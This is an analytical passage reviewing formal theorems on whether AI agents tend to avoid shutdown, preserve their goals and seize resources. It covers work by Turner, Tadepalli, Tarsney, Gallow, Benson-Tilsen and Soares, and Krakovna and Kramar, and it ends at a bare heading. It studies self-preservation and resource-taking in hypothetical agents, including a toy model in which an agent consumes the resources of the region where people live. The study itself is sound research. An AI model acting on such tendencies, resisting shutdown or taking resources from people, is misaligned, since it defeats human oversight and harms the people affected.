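Turner also compared these goals with rewards for states, using a 2-by-2 image. Surviving gives 4⁴⁹ histories (about 3 × 10²⁹), but there are far fewer outcomes to count if only the final image matters. Turner counted all 16 possible images, but only eight are reachable, because each action flips exactly one pixel and 50 flips leave the parity of the number of black pixels unchanged. This lowers the guarantee for average reward from 16/17 to 8/9. Either guarantee is much weaker than the one for histories, and Turner inferred that giving a highly capable agent a random goal over observation histories might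 be far more dangerous than giving it a random reward function.

The deadline T is still necessary. Without it there are infinitely many histories, and Turner notes that some key results fail, partly because it is unclear which histories in an infinite set count as non-dominated. He defends the deadline by arguing that a finite mind can consider only finitely many outcomes and plan only finitely far ahead.

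### What the camera shows after death

The theorem's numbers depend on the assumption that once an agent has been shut down, its outputs leave no trace in what its camera shows. Partial observability helps the shutdown argument here. Even if the atoms of a reversible world record everything a disconnected robot does, the observation history is the same whatever the robot does if the camera doesn't show those records. Turner notes that reversible physics does not remove the tendency once the agent has only a partial view.

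The copies always exist in a deterministic environment, because each policy leads to exactly one history and any two histories can be swapped, but they may not exist when there is noise. Suppose an agent either dies at once or makes ten yes-or-no choices that it can see on its camera, and each history's utility is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

| Camera while the agent is active | Camera after death | Chance that dying is best |
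|---|---|---|
| Its choices | One fixed picture | 0.1% |
| Its choices and a coin toss after each | One fixed picture | about 22% |
| Its choices and a coin toss after each | Ten coin tosses | practically 0 |
| Its choices | Ten outputs that no longer do anything | 50% |

In the second row, the agent can react to each coin toss but can't control it. Its best plan has an expected utility of about 0.78, compared with 0.999 when there are no tosses. The fixed picture's utility is a single random draw, which exceeds 0.78 about 22 per cent of the time. Adding steps barely lowers that percentage, because every extra choice comes with an extra toss. In the third row, dying also has a random outcome, one of 1,024 histories whose average utility is almost certain to be close to 0.5.

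The case in the second row can reverse the tendency for some utility functions. Suppose a function gives 1 to 60 per cent of histories and 0 to the rest. In 60 per cent of its rearrangements, dying guarantees a utility of 1. An active agent can guarantee itself 1 in fewer than one rearrangement in 200, so dying is the better choice in about 60 per cent of the orbit. Turner's result holds for deterministic observations, but real cameras are noisy, and a dead agent's observations may well be less noisy than a live agent's.

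Goals defined over observation histories also reward influence over what the agent observes rather than over the world. A program that controls a power grid but receives only "command accepted" after each step has one possible observation history, whatever it does to the grid. Under such a goal, it has no more options than it would if it were switched off.

### Preferences instead of utilities

Some arguments about AI start from consistent preferences rather than a given utility function. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences between lotteries satisfy a few axioms, the agent acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. For example, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. The utility function is unique except for its zero point and its unit.

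In *When Most VNM-Coherent Preference Orderings Have Convergent Instrumental Incentives*, Turner extends his counts from utility functions to preference orderings. He shows that relabelling the outcomes in an ordering relabels its utility function in the same way. Each ordering in an orbit, the set of orderings produced by relabelling, therefore matches one utility function in the corresponding orbit, and the same share of each orbit favours staying active. For example, suppose an agent ranks three outcomes in the order "off", "left", "right". Swapping the labels "off" and "left" gives an agent that ranks "left" first. Of the six possible strict rankings, two put "off" first and the other four put "left" or "right" first.

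Turner concludes that coherent preferences are evidence that an agent will stay alive and keep its options open where his theorems apply, but are evidence of nothing when they rank histories that include actions. The equivalence is correct, but it counts as evidence only if we also think relabelled orderings are about equally likely. The result depends mostly on the decision to rank outcomes that a dead agent can no longer influence, and the axioms contribute little. As Shah points out, in a deterministic world they require little more than a consistent ranking, and a consistent ranking of action sequences can favour anything.

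### Which goals agents are likely to have

Turner argues that we should expect the dangerous kind of goal because of how people structure reward functions. These functions usually add up a score over time, and they score an observation or a state because nobody has a practical way to grade an exact history of the universe. An agent that can earn points repeatedly has a reason to protect its ability to keep earning them. Turner also suggested, without proof, that power-seeking goals might dominate among simple computable utility functions.

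But some goals over actions are simple too, as Turner himself pointed out in the debate about logs. Shah's rule about the letter A can be written in one line. Such goals also appear in proposed AI designs. Turner's post mentions approval-directed agents, which would select actions by whether an overseer would approve of them instead of by the future they lead to.

Weighting goals by simplicity also undermines the huge ratios. In a comment on Turner's post, Shah first argued that the ratios would hold if we weighted goals by the length of their descriptions, because rearranging a goal adds only a small constant to its length. He later withdrew the argument. The description must also specify which rearrangement we mean, and picking out one history among 10¹⁹⁶ typically takes about 650 bits. A standard simplicity weighting halves a goal's weight for each extra bit, so each rearranged goal has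 about 1/10¹⁹⁶ of the original's weight, and all 10¹⁹⁶ together weigh roughly as much as the original. Simple goals may still favour survival, as Shah continued to expect, but we can no longer infer this from the number of rearranged goals.

A better argument starts from how developers choose and train agents. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is dangerous, replied to Shah that scoring agents on later outcomes during training would remove preferences for running in circles. Another commenter pointed out that this adds the premise Shah had said was missing, a reason to expect agents to care about outcomes. Shah thinks people are likely to build goal-directed agents and objects only to deriving this from the axioms.

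In 2023, Turner added a note to his post on observation histories. He stood by its technical claims but called it practically irrelevant to alignment. He wrote that reward functions are not an agent's goals and that real policies are not optimal.

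## Counting reachable outcomes instead of cycles

Turner's theorem about observation histories no longer assumed an MDP, but it still assumed that the agent maximizes expected utility. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the expected-utility assumption as well. Its theorem compares two sets of outcomes, where an outcome can be a final state, a whole trajectory or an item the agent has picked up. Because the theorem doesn't rely on cycles, it can cover a world that never repeats, as long as we can say what the outcomes are and how the agent's choice among them depends on its goal.

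### What "retargetable" means

Suppose there are d possible outcomes. An outcome lottery is a list of d probabilities, one for each outcome, that add up to 1. In a deterministic world, each policy leads to a lottery with all its probability on one outcome. An RSD is also an outcome lottery, with states as the outcomes.

The targeting parameter θ is what we vary to change the agent's behavior. It may be a utility function with one number per outcome, or the reward function that a developer uses in training. The decision function p(X | θ) is the probability that the agent brings about an outcome in the set X when the parameter is θ. As before, the orbit of θ contains all its rearrangements.

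Let A be a small set of outcomes, such as those that can follow shutdown, and B a larger one. The decision function is retargetable from A to B if some rearrangement turns every parameter that favours A into one that favours B. It is n-fold retargetable if, in each orbit, there are n such rearrangements that meet these conditions:

- Each one reverses the choice. If p(A | θ) is greater than p(B | θ), then B is more likely than A after the rearrangement.
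- Each one produces an allowed parameter. If a developer only ever uses positive rewards, for example, parameters with negative rewards don't count.
- No two of them ever produce the same parameter, even from different starting points.

The theorem then states that in every orbit, at least n times as many parameters favour B as favour A. The proof works like the one for observation histories. Suppose m members of an orbit favour A. Each of the n rearrangements turns them into m parameters that favour B, which are all different because we can undo the rearrangement. The last condition ensures that the n resulting groups don't overlap, so at least nm members of the orbit favour B.

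This proof is simpler than the one for cycles because it assumes more. The theorem about cycles needed the condition on shared states to guarantee that swapping rewards would change which cycle was best. This proof instead assumes retargetability, which by definition requires that rearranging the parameter changes the choice. The difficult part is showing that a particular agent is retargetable.

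### Three outcomes and eight ways of choosing

Turner and Tadepalli's main example is a simplified Pac-Man with three possible endings: a ghost kills Pac-Man, he eats a cherry, or he eats an apple. A contains only the ghost ending, and B contains the two fruit endings. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to the endings in six ways. The table shows how many of the six make survival more likely than death.

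| How the agent chooses | Favour survival | Tie | Favour the ghost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Lowest utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Boltzmann, temperature 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Boltzmann, temperature 20 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Satisficing, threshold 7 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Satisficing, threshold 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| At random | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always the ghost | 0 | 0 | 6 |

A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses each ending with a probability proportional to e^(utility/temperature). At temperature 1, it chooses an ending worth 10 about 99.3 per cent of the time, so it behaves almost like a maximizer. At temperature 20, even when the ghost is worth 10, the agent chooses it only 42 per cent of the time and chooses one of the two fruits the other 58 per cent.

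A satisficer chooses at random among the endings whose utility reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 3, the endings worth 10 and 5 both qualify. If the ghost is one of them, the satisficer is equally likely to choose the ghost or a fruit. Turner and Tadepalli state that two thirds of the arrangements strictly favour survival for this satisficer too, but only two of the six do. The theorem still holds because no arrangement favours the ghost.

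The random agent ignores utilities. It survives two thirds of the time because two of the three endings involve survival. The theorem therefore covers agents that have no goal, and for them a "tendency to seek power" means only that the larger set contains more endings.

Turner and Tadepalli prove a general result for agents whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of their options. If a set of options B contains n copies of a set A, and each relabelling that produces a copy leaves the full set of options unchanged, then at least n times as many utility functions in every orbit favour B as favour A. When every outcome is certain, n is the size of B divided by the size of A, rounded down. If B has three outcomes and A has two, n is therefore only 1, though Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that the ratio of 3/2 holds.

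The same argument strengthens the theorem about cycles. In the two-room example, the agent can stay in L1, R1 or R2 as well as in shutdown, so n = 3. In every orbit, then, at least three times as many reward functions favour another ending as favour shutdown. In the orbit counted earlier, 1,210 favoured another ending and 321 favoured shutdown, a ratio of about 3.8 to 1.

An agent with a built-in preference for particular outcomes can favour the option with fewer endings. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over its options, ranks the options by expected utility, and draws at random from the top fraction q of the distribution. Turner and Tadepalli prove their result for a uniform base distribution. If the base instead gives the ghost 90 per cent and each fruit 5 per cent, and q is one half, the quantilizer chooses the ghost 100 per cent of the time when it is the best ending, 90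 per cent when it is in the middle and 80 per cent when it is the worst. It therefore favours the ghost in all six arrangements, although B has twice as many endings as A.

### Leaving the first room in Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli apply the theorem to a larger environment, Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. They ask whether an agent leaves the first room within 1,000 steps. The outcomes are the screens it could see at step 1,000. B contains the screens that are possible only if the agent has left the room, and A contains the rest. An agent that leaves and comes back may end on a screen in A, so the comparison can only understate how often agents leave.

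Suppose the parameter assigns a reward to every possible screen, and the agent brings about the final screen with the highest reward. The game is deterministic, so n is the number of screens in B divided by the number in A, rounded down. Turner and Tadepalli argue, without counting the screens, that n is large because leaving makes many more rooms, scores and inventories possible.

Developers rarely assign a separate reward to every screen, so the analysis also covers a reward that adds up a fixed amount for each item the agent holds at the end. Only four numbers determine this reward, one for each type of item. An agent that stays in the first room can end up with a key or nothing. One that leaves can end up with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet, which gives n = 3. The huge ratio for arbitrary rewards over screens therefore falls to three to one for a reward that a developer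 might use.

Both results assume that the agent finds the best final screen. In practice, an agent trained by reinforcement learning can only learn to reach what it discovers during training. The decision function then represents the whole training process, with the reward as input and the trained agent's behaviour as output. DQN, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, scored zero in published tests on this game, so Turner and Tadepalli infer that it never reached even the first key. If only items earn rewards, DQN receives zero reward whatever the items are worth, so it learns to stay in the first room however those rewards are rearranged.

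They then consider an algorithm that can also explore the three rooms to the right, where there is a sword. They argue that if each item has a different positive reward, an agent that stays must value the key above the sword, so swapping the two rewards would make it leave. They are right that reward-maximizing agents would leave, but the swap is not the reason. They also list a key and a sword together among the reachable inventories, so such an agent would leave under either assignment of rewards.

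The Montezuma's Revenge analysis is semi-formal and includes no new training runs. The only learning process for which Turner and Tadepalli prove retargetability is much simpler. It tries five first moves over 100 trials, then keeps the one with the highest estimated reward. Their bound implies that if it picks a move at random in a tenth of the trials, it misses the best move at most 8 per cent of the time. They speculate that more capable algorithms will generally be more retargetable, because exploring well lets a developer direct an agent to a distant outcome. Their example is Go-Explore, an algorithm that solved the game.

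The argument works only if the rewards differ. If every reward is zero, rearranging them changes nothing, and an agent that stays put by default will still stay put. Turner and Tadepalli exclude this case. In a 2023 note on *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a post about his earlier theorems, Turner credited his 2022 paper with Tadepalli with moving away from optimal policies and treating reward functions more realistically.

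### Applying the theorem to a world that never repeats

A delivery robot might operate in a world with a running clock, a motor that wears down and a complete record of the robot's movements. No full state repeats, so there are no RSDs to count. The robot can shut down immediately and leave a parcel in the van, or stay active and unload it into one of nine bays.

To use the theorem, we choose a finite horizon, such as 1,000 steps. With two moves available per step, there are about 10³⁰¹ sequences of moves. But if the robot's goal depends only on where the parcel ends up, the resulting trajectories fall into ten outcome classes. Shutdown leads to one class and staying active can lead to any of the other nine, so n = 9. In every orbit, at least nine times as many goals favour staying active as favour shutting down.

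These classes can be much coarser than the groups of states discussed earlier, because we don't need to use them to predict what happens next. The state of the robot's motor may affect every step it takes, but we can ignore it if the robot can still reach all nine bays.

To conclude that most such robots would avoid shutdown, we also have to show that their goals distinguish between the bays. If a robot only cares whether someone has unloaded the parcel, the nine bays form a single class, the same number as shutdown. A goal that distinguishes between the outputs of a disconnected robot adds classes to the shutdown side, as the action log did.

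The robot must also be able to reach each class when that class is best for its goal. Suppose training teaches it to find only three of the bays, and it stays switched off whenever the best place for the parcel is one of the other six. If the ten classes have different utilities, each is the best in a tenth of the arrangements, so the robot stays active in only 30 per cent of them. A robot that settles for the best class it can reach would stay active in 75 per cent. So we can't tell what a trained robot will do from the number of classes that are physically possible.

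Chance can also prevent the larger set from containing copies of the smaller one. Suppose the robot reaches the bay it aims for with probability 84 per cent and each of the other eight with probability 2 per cent, while shutdown leaves the parcel in the van for certain. No active plan is then a copy of shutdown, because none has a certain outcome. If each class's utility is an independent uniform draw between 0 and 1, shutdown is best with probability 17 per cent, compared with 10 per cent without the errors. But as with cycles that almost match, the count can reverse within a single orbit. If a goal gives −1 to one class and 0 to the rest, nine arrangements out of ten favour shutdown, because in those nine the −1 falls on a bay, and every active plan has at least a 2 per cent chance of ending there.

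The horizon can change the answer too. Suppose the corridor in the earlier example is 1,000 steps long, with 999 places to stay at the end. With a horizon of 900 steps, entering the corridor and shutting down each lead to one final state, so each is best half the time if utilities are drawn IID from a continuous distribution. With a horizon of 1,100 steps, shutdown is best only 0.1 per cent of the time. If the horizon extends past heat death, all the options may tie, as they did for average reward. The horizon therefore has to come from the agent's goal or from how far ahead it can plan.

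Some goals don't need a horizon. The theorem rearranges a finite list of d items, but the world may be infinite. If a goal depends only on which bay the parcel stays in forever, there are ten classes however long the world lasts. The theorem doesn't cover the example where an agent should always stop later, because that example has infinitely many classes. Turner and Tadepalli point out that their theorem doesn't assume a finite environment, but they don't yet see how to apply it to partially observable environments with infinitely many states.

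### Where the list of outcomes comes from

A critic could object that the list of outcomes now determines the answer, much as the choice of states did before, and that the theorem gives no guidance on which list to use.

An example from Montezuma's Revenge strengthens the objection. Suppose the agent has five possible first moves and will die unless it moves down. If the parameter assigns a reward to each first move, the four other moves outnumber "down", so most parameters lead to death. If the parameter instead assigns a reward to each final screen of the same game, most parameters lead the agent to move down, because it has to survive to reach most of the screens.

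Counting outcomes may give the wrong answer even when the list of outcomes is fixed. In another of Turner and Tadepalli's examples, the parameter is a whole number from 1 to 6, and Pac-Man goes to the ghost only if it is 1. He survives for five of the six numbers, although only two of the three endings are fruits. If we change the rule so that he goes to the ghost for every number from 1 to 5, he survives for only one, with the same three endings. Counting outcomes works only when the parameter treats all outcomes alike, as a utility function does for an agent that compares expected utilities.

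The reply is that nobody can choose the list freely, because it is an empirical fact about the agent's goals. For a delivery robot, it depends on whether the robot's goal distinguishes between the bays and whether its training responds to rewards for final results. Turner defended his MDPs similarly, arguing that an agent's actual interface determines its states. Turner and Tadepalli also give a reason to expect the dangerous kind of list. A useful training method has to produce agents for many different tasks, so developers will want methods they can direct towards many final outcomes. They consider agents that are retargetable only over actions less worrying but also less useful.

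This answers the objection that the list is arbitrary, but a training method that can produce agents for many tasks doesn't make every rearrangement of a goal equally likely. A delivery company would probably reward its robot only for using one of the nine bays, never for leaving the parcel in the van. A competent robot would then have a reason to stay active under every goal the company gives it, whether there were nine bays or one. That conclusion comes from knowing what the company wants, and it would hold even if there were more ways to fail than to succeed.

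## Power in finite decision trees

Some models of power-seeking do not rely on cycles. In a finite decision tree, an agent makes a limited number of choices, with chance events along the way, and every path ends in a final outcome. No path returns to an earlier point, so a tree can describe a world that never repeats, as long as the agent's goal depends only on the final outcome.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) uses finite decision trees to ask whether power is useful for most goals. His agent maximizes expected utility, and its utility function can assign any numbers to the final outcomes.

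### Power as a larger set of lotteries

A strategy specifies what the agent does at every choice it might face. Each strategy produces a lottery over final outcomes. An agent that can choose from more lotteries has more power in Tarsney's sense. He makes "more" precise in several ways:

- **Inclusion:** one tree offers every lottery that the other offers, and some others.
- **Interiority:** every lottery in the weaker tree lies strictly inside the stronger tree's set. Starting from any of them, an agent in the stronger tree could shift the probabilities slightly in any direction.
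- **Permuted inclusion and permuted interiority:** the same relations hold after we relabel the outcomes of the weaker tree.

He then imagines an agent whose goal we know nothing about. Its utility function comes from a probability distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no region of possible utility functions, and gives zero probability to valuing every outcome equally. Treating outcomes alike serves the same purpose as counting the members of an orbit.

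A ranking of trees is weakly convergent if such an agent is never less likely to choose the higher-ranked tree than the lower-ranked one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose the higher-ranked tree, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. The agent breaks ties by tossing a coin.

Suppose a parcel can end up in bay A, B or C. If the delivery robot shuts down, a worker puts the parcel in a random bay. If the robot stays active, it can aim for any bay, and the parcel has a 60 per cent chance of ending up there and a 20 per cent chance of ending up in each of the others. The robot can reproduce the worker's lottery by aiming at random, and that lottery lies strictly inside the set of lotteries the robot can achieve. If A, B and C have utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, aiming for A gives an expected utility of 0.7, while shutting down gives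 0.5. Interiority is absolutely convergent because an active robot can always move some probability from a worse bay to a better one, which makes staying active better for every goal that doesn't value all the bays equally.

Suppose the robot can only aim for bay A or leave the parcel to the worker. Inclusion still holds, but interiority doesn't. With independent uniform utilities, half the time the robot gains from aiming at A. The rest of the time it does best to leave the parcel to the worker, which is as good as shutting down. If ties are split evenly, it therefore stays active 75 per cent of the time. Inclusion is strictly but not absolutely convergent.

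Tarsney thinks these relations cover several familiar instrumental goals. A destroyed agent has only one lottery available, and a surviving agent could roughly reproduce it by doing nothing. Free information never removes a lottery, since the agent can ignore what it learns. Money or computing power may expand the set of available lotteries in every direction. But he accepts that inclusion and interiority are very demanding, because most real choices rule out some possibilities.

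### Relabelling more than two outcomes

The permuted relations can compare trees with different outcomes. Tarsney states that permuted inclusion is weakly convergent and permuted interiority strictly convergent. Both claims are false as stated, although a small restriction repairs them. Consider two lotteries over the bays:

| | Bay A | Bay B | Bay C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
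| Right | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Relabelling A as B, B as C and C as A turns the left lottery into the right one, but this does not guarantee that the agent is equally likely to choose either. Suppose the goal gives one bay a utility close to 1 and the others close to 0, with each bay equally likely to be the valuable one. The right lottery is better if the valuable bay is B or C, so the agent chooses it two thirds of the time. Replacing the left lottery with a small set of lotteries around it gives a counterexample for permuted interiority.

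The proof assumes that a set of lotteries and its relabelled version are equally likely to come out ahead. That is true if we swap labels in pairs, because repeating the swap restores the original. Rotating three labels twice doesn't restore the original. Turner and colleagues define copies by pairwise swaps, and the same restriction makes Tarsney's proofs work.

Even with this restriction, extra lotteries may make no difference. In one of his examples, going up leads to three outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the first two outcomes turns the upper lottery into the first of the lower two. But going up is better whenever the first outcome has more utility than the second, and going down is better whenever it has less, so each direction is best half the time.

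### Kinds of power that cannot be ranked

Some pairs of trees have no general ranking. Tarsney proves this with a choice between two powers over four outcomes. The power to exclude lets the agent rule out one outcome and face equal chances of the other three. The power to promote lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

| Utilities of the four outcomes | Value of excluding one | Value of promoting one |
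|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please mainly wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Rearranging the utilities doesn't change either comparison, so excluding is the more likely choice under every distribution in one orbit, and promoting is the more likely choice under every distribution in the other. With independent uniform utilities, each power is best exactly half the time. So no ranking that covers every pair of trees can predict the more likely choice for all the distributions he allows. A numerical measure such as POWER can rank every pair, but only for a particular distribution of goals, and the option with more POWER isn't always the more likely choice.

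The problem mostly disappears if one option offers absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No lottery can then be better than what the agent already has. Suppose the delivery robot can see where the parcel landed and try again. With up to k attempts, it can get the parcel into any bay it chooses with probability 1 − 0.4ᵏ. If two bays are equally good, it stops as soon as the parcel is in either. But to stay active, it must accept some risk that the parcel gets permanently stuck in the worst bay. The last three columns show the largest risk it would accept, for three sets of utilities.

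| Attempts | Reaches chosen bay | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 44% | 29% | 17% |
| 2 | 84% | 60% | 43% | 31% |
| 3 | 94% | 64% | 47% | 33% |
| Absolute power | 100% | 67% | 50% | 33% |

Expected utility changes continuously with the available lotteries, so near-absolute power is almost as attractive as absolute power. Tarsney concludes that the thesis is more informative about agents with a good chance of such power than about agents in a world like today's, where seeking power is risky and rules out things like a quiet life. Even absolute power need not leave others with less power. In his example, friends ordering a pizza would each defer to anyone who suggested different toppings, so each of them can choose any toppings. He expects agents to compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to each other.

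### Random desires about whole worlds

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow reaches a more sceptical conclusion, partly because he distinguishes outcomes more finely. His superintelligent agent, Sia, has desires about complete ways the world could go. Each of these includes the act she chooses, so two different acts never lead to the same world.

For the delivery robot, "bay A after shutdown" and "bay A while active" now count as separate outcomes. The active robot can no longer reproduce the shutdown lottery, so neither inclusion nor interiority holds. Staying active was always best before, but if all six outcomes have independent uniform utilities, it is now best only about two thirds of the time. Tarsney concedes that absolute power may be impossible if we distinguish outcomes finely enough, because an agent that has seized power can't bring about a world in which it never did so.

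Gallow assumes that the utilities of different worlds are independent, have the same mean and are symmetric around it. If Sia has only two complete plans, she is then equally likely to prefer either one. When she has more than two, Gallow finds three biases.

**Leaving less to chance.** An uncertain plan's expected utility averages over many worlds, so it tends to stay near the mean and is less likely to be the highest. If the utilities are normally distributed, the spread of this average is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities. Suppose Sia can choose a guaranteed world, a coin toss between two worlds, or a random draw from ten, and no two options share a world.

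| Plan | Relative spread | Chance of being best |
|---|---|---|
| One certain world | 1 | 39% |
| One of two worlds | 0.71 | 34% |
| One of ten worlds | 0.32 | 27% |

Gallow also proves that each of n acts is best with probability at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. With three acts this minimum is 25 per cent, so no act can be best with probability above 50 per cent. He sees no reason why acquiring resources or improving one's own thinking should generally leave less to chance. Self-improvement may leave more to chance, because Sia doesn't know what she will choose afterwards.

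**Keeping desires.** Suppose Sia can keep her desires and then choose a or b, or change them in a way that will make her choose a. If she keeps them, she gets whichever of two worlds she prefers. If she changes them, she gets a third. If the three utilities are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, she keeps her desires with probability 2/3. This assumes she judges the change by her present desires. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a colleague, disputes that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.

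Each day, Sia can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or keep her choices open by waiting for the next one. If there are five prizes and their utilities are independent and identically distributed, she waits on the first day with probability 4/5. With 100 prizes, that probability is 99/100. The calculation is the same for an agent choosing between shutdown and many places to stay.

Gallow distinguishes this bias from a desire to survive. Suppose Sia can stop safely or play a round of Russian roulette, with a 1-in-6 chance of death. If she survives, she can stop or play once more. If each of the five possible endings has an independent, normally distributed utility, Sia plays at least once with probability 64 per cent, because two of her three plans involve playing. Her random desires are as likely to favour death as life, whereas a person would stop because people value their own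 survival.

### Single plans and groups of plans

A commenter on Gallow's draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, described an environment with a million steps in which an agent can improve its technology early on, and expected most random goals to favour doing so. Gallow replied that power-seeking plans are more numerous, which favours them, but less predictable, which counts against them, and that he didn't know which effect would be larger in this example. He was confident only of his result about pairs of complete plans. The commenter objected that comparing two plans doesn't settle the question, because nearly all the best plans could still begin by improving technology.

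As a simple example, suppose shutdown leads to one certain world, while staying active allows nine plans, each of which leads at random to one of m worlds. All the worlds are different and have independent normal utilities. Shutdown is best with probability 10 per cent for m = 1, 24 per cent for m = 4 and 44 per cent for m = 100. This probability can never exceed 50 per cent, because shutdown has to beat all nine plans and beats any one of them only half the time.

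So under Gallow's assumptions, unpredictability can almost erase the bias towards staying active but can't reverse it if shutdown is a single plan. The commenter was right that the result about pairs doesn't rule out convergence. The assumption of symmetric utilities matters, though, because it excludes lopsided goals like the one in the camera example, for which dying was usually best. If shutdown is followed by many plans that Sia's desires distinguish, her bias towards staying active can also disappear, as it did with the action log.

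Gallow is also right that saying Sia is biased towards an act is a much weaker claim than saying Sia will probably perform it. An act can be more likely than each alternative and still be unlikely. And even if more wealth would help someone achieve their goals, they may reasonably decide that getting it isn't worth the time or the risk. Thorstad makes a similar distinction between what would help achieve a goal and what an agent will pursue.

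### Taking resources

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) describes how an agent acquires resources, which neither of these approaches does. Thorstad points out that its theorem, unlike most power-seeking theorems, doesn't build on the model of Turner and colleagues.

The model divides the universe into a finite number of regions. At each step, the agent allocates its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. The resources in a region determine which actions the agent can take there, and these actions can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent halts after a finite number of steps. Its utility is the sum of separate utilities for each region's final state, so nothing has to repeat, and rewards along the way don't count.

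The theorems concern a region whose state doesn't matter to the agent. Suppose the agent can gather resources there without losing any of those it uses. The model calls this a "cheap lunch", or a "free lunch" if it needs no resources to begin with. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove the following:

- If the cheap lunch uses only resources that an optimal strategy leaves free, then some optimal strategy gathers resources in the region. This may be a tie, because the agent may have no use for them.
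- If those resources would allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could achieve without them, every optimal strategy gathers resources in the region.
- The same is true if the agent cares somewhat about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the greatest difference the region's state could make to its utility.

For example, suppose the agent can achieve a utility of 100 elsewhere without the region's resources and 110 with them. If the region's state can change the agent's utility by at most 5, the agent will gather resources there. If the state can change it by 20, the theorem doesn't determine whether the agent will do so.

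These results hold for every utility function that meets the conditions, because free resources add strategies without removing any. They don't depend on random goals or on counting. But the theorems guarantee only one action that gathers resources, and an agent could take what it needs and leave the rest.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares also describe a toy universe in which the agent takes nearly everything. Each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it values. It can destroy a bit to gain one unit of energy, and spend one unit to flip another bit. Suppose people live in a region with the bits 1, 1, 0, 0, and another region has four 0s, each worth 1 if flipped. The agent changes the people's region whether or not it values the bits there. If it doesn't value them, it destroys all four to get the energy to flip the other region's 0s. If a 1 in the people's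 region is worth 2, it destroys bits from the other region and turns the people's bits into 1, 1, 1, 1.

The agent burns everything because it can always use more energy, burning has no other downside, and nobody can resist. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that Earth would also be worth exploiting, since a square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and holds about 10⁸ joules in biomass. They conclude that a powerful agent indifferent to people would trade with them only if it gained more by trading than by taking what it wanted. Taking might gain it more, but the theorems don't estimate how much human resistance would reduce that gain. In the model, the agent also knows exactly what its actions will do.

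### What a longer tree adds

The models use different ideas of an option, and these lead to different conclusions about shutdown and resources.

| Model | What counts as an option | Avoiding shutdown | Taking resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | A cycle the agent can settle in | Best for most goals if there is another 1-cycle | Conjectured for patient agents |
| Tarsney | A lottery over final outcomes | More likely than not if an active agent can reproduce the shutdown lottery | Favoured if resources widen the set of lotteries |
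| Gallow | A complete plan | No general bias, but likely if staying active allows many more plans | No general bias |
| Benson-Tilsen and Soares | A strategy the agent's resources allow | Not proved | Always optimal if the net gain is positive |

Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their model can represent death only crudely, because the agent stands outside the universe it acts on. For example, a rule could make the agent's actions stop having any effect once a region enters a certain state.

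The effect of making a tree deeper depends on what the extra steps add. If every sequence of an active agent's choices leads to a separate outcome with an IID continuous utility, each extra yes-or-no choice roughly halves the chance that shutdown is best. If the goal depends only on which of three bays the parcel reaches, extra steps add no outcomes. They can make the robot more accurate, as in the table of attempts, or make no difference if its first move is irreversible. If each step also brings a chance event whose result matters to the goal, longer plans become harder to predict, which is why deeper trees barely helped the agent with the noisy camera.

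More time can also make resources worth taking. A solar panel that takes ten units of energy to build and produces one per step yields a net gain only if it runs for more than ten steps. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use solar panels to illustrate a "cheap lunch", but their formal definition requires every step to return the resources it uses, so a panel that returns its energy only later doesn't qualify. An agent may still build one, depending on how many steps it has left, which the theorems don't address.

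## Trained models and long-running software agents

The models of power discussed so far either draw an agent's goal at random or impose conditions on it. A trained system gets its goal from training, which rules out many possible goals. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) ask whether an agent still tends to avoid shutdown if its goal has to fit its training. They prove that it does under several assumptions, including that the agent can keep returning to the same state.

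### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar model the agent's environment as a finite MDP with a discount rate γ. The agent visits only some of the states during training. A reward function is training-compatible if it makes the trained agent's action optimal in every state visited during training. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal, that this goal works like a reward function, and that the agent is equally likely to learn any training-compatible reward function.

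In the video game CoinRun, an agent was trained on levels where the coin was always at the end. Its behavior during training was consistent with both "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level". In tests with the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

In the shutdown setting, the trained agent is in a new state. One action leads to a terminal state with certainty, and the others lead elsewhere. During training, the agent never visited the terminal state or any other state it can now reach, and no reward is negative. Nobody has asked the agent to shut down, so "avoiding shutdown" can mean carrying on with its work.

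### Swapping two rewards

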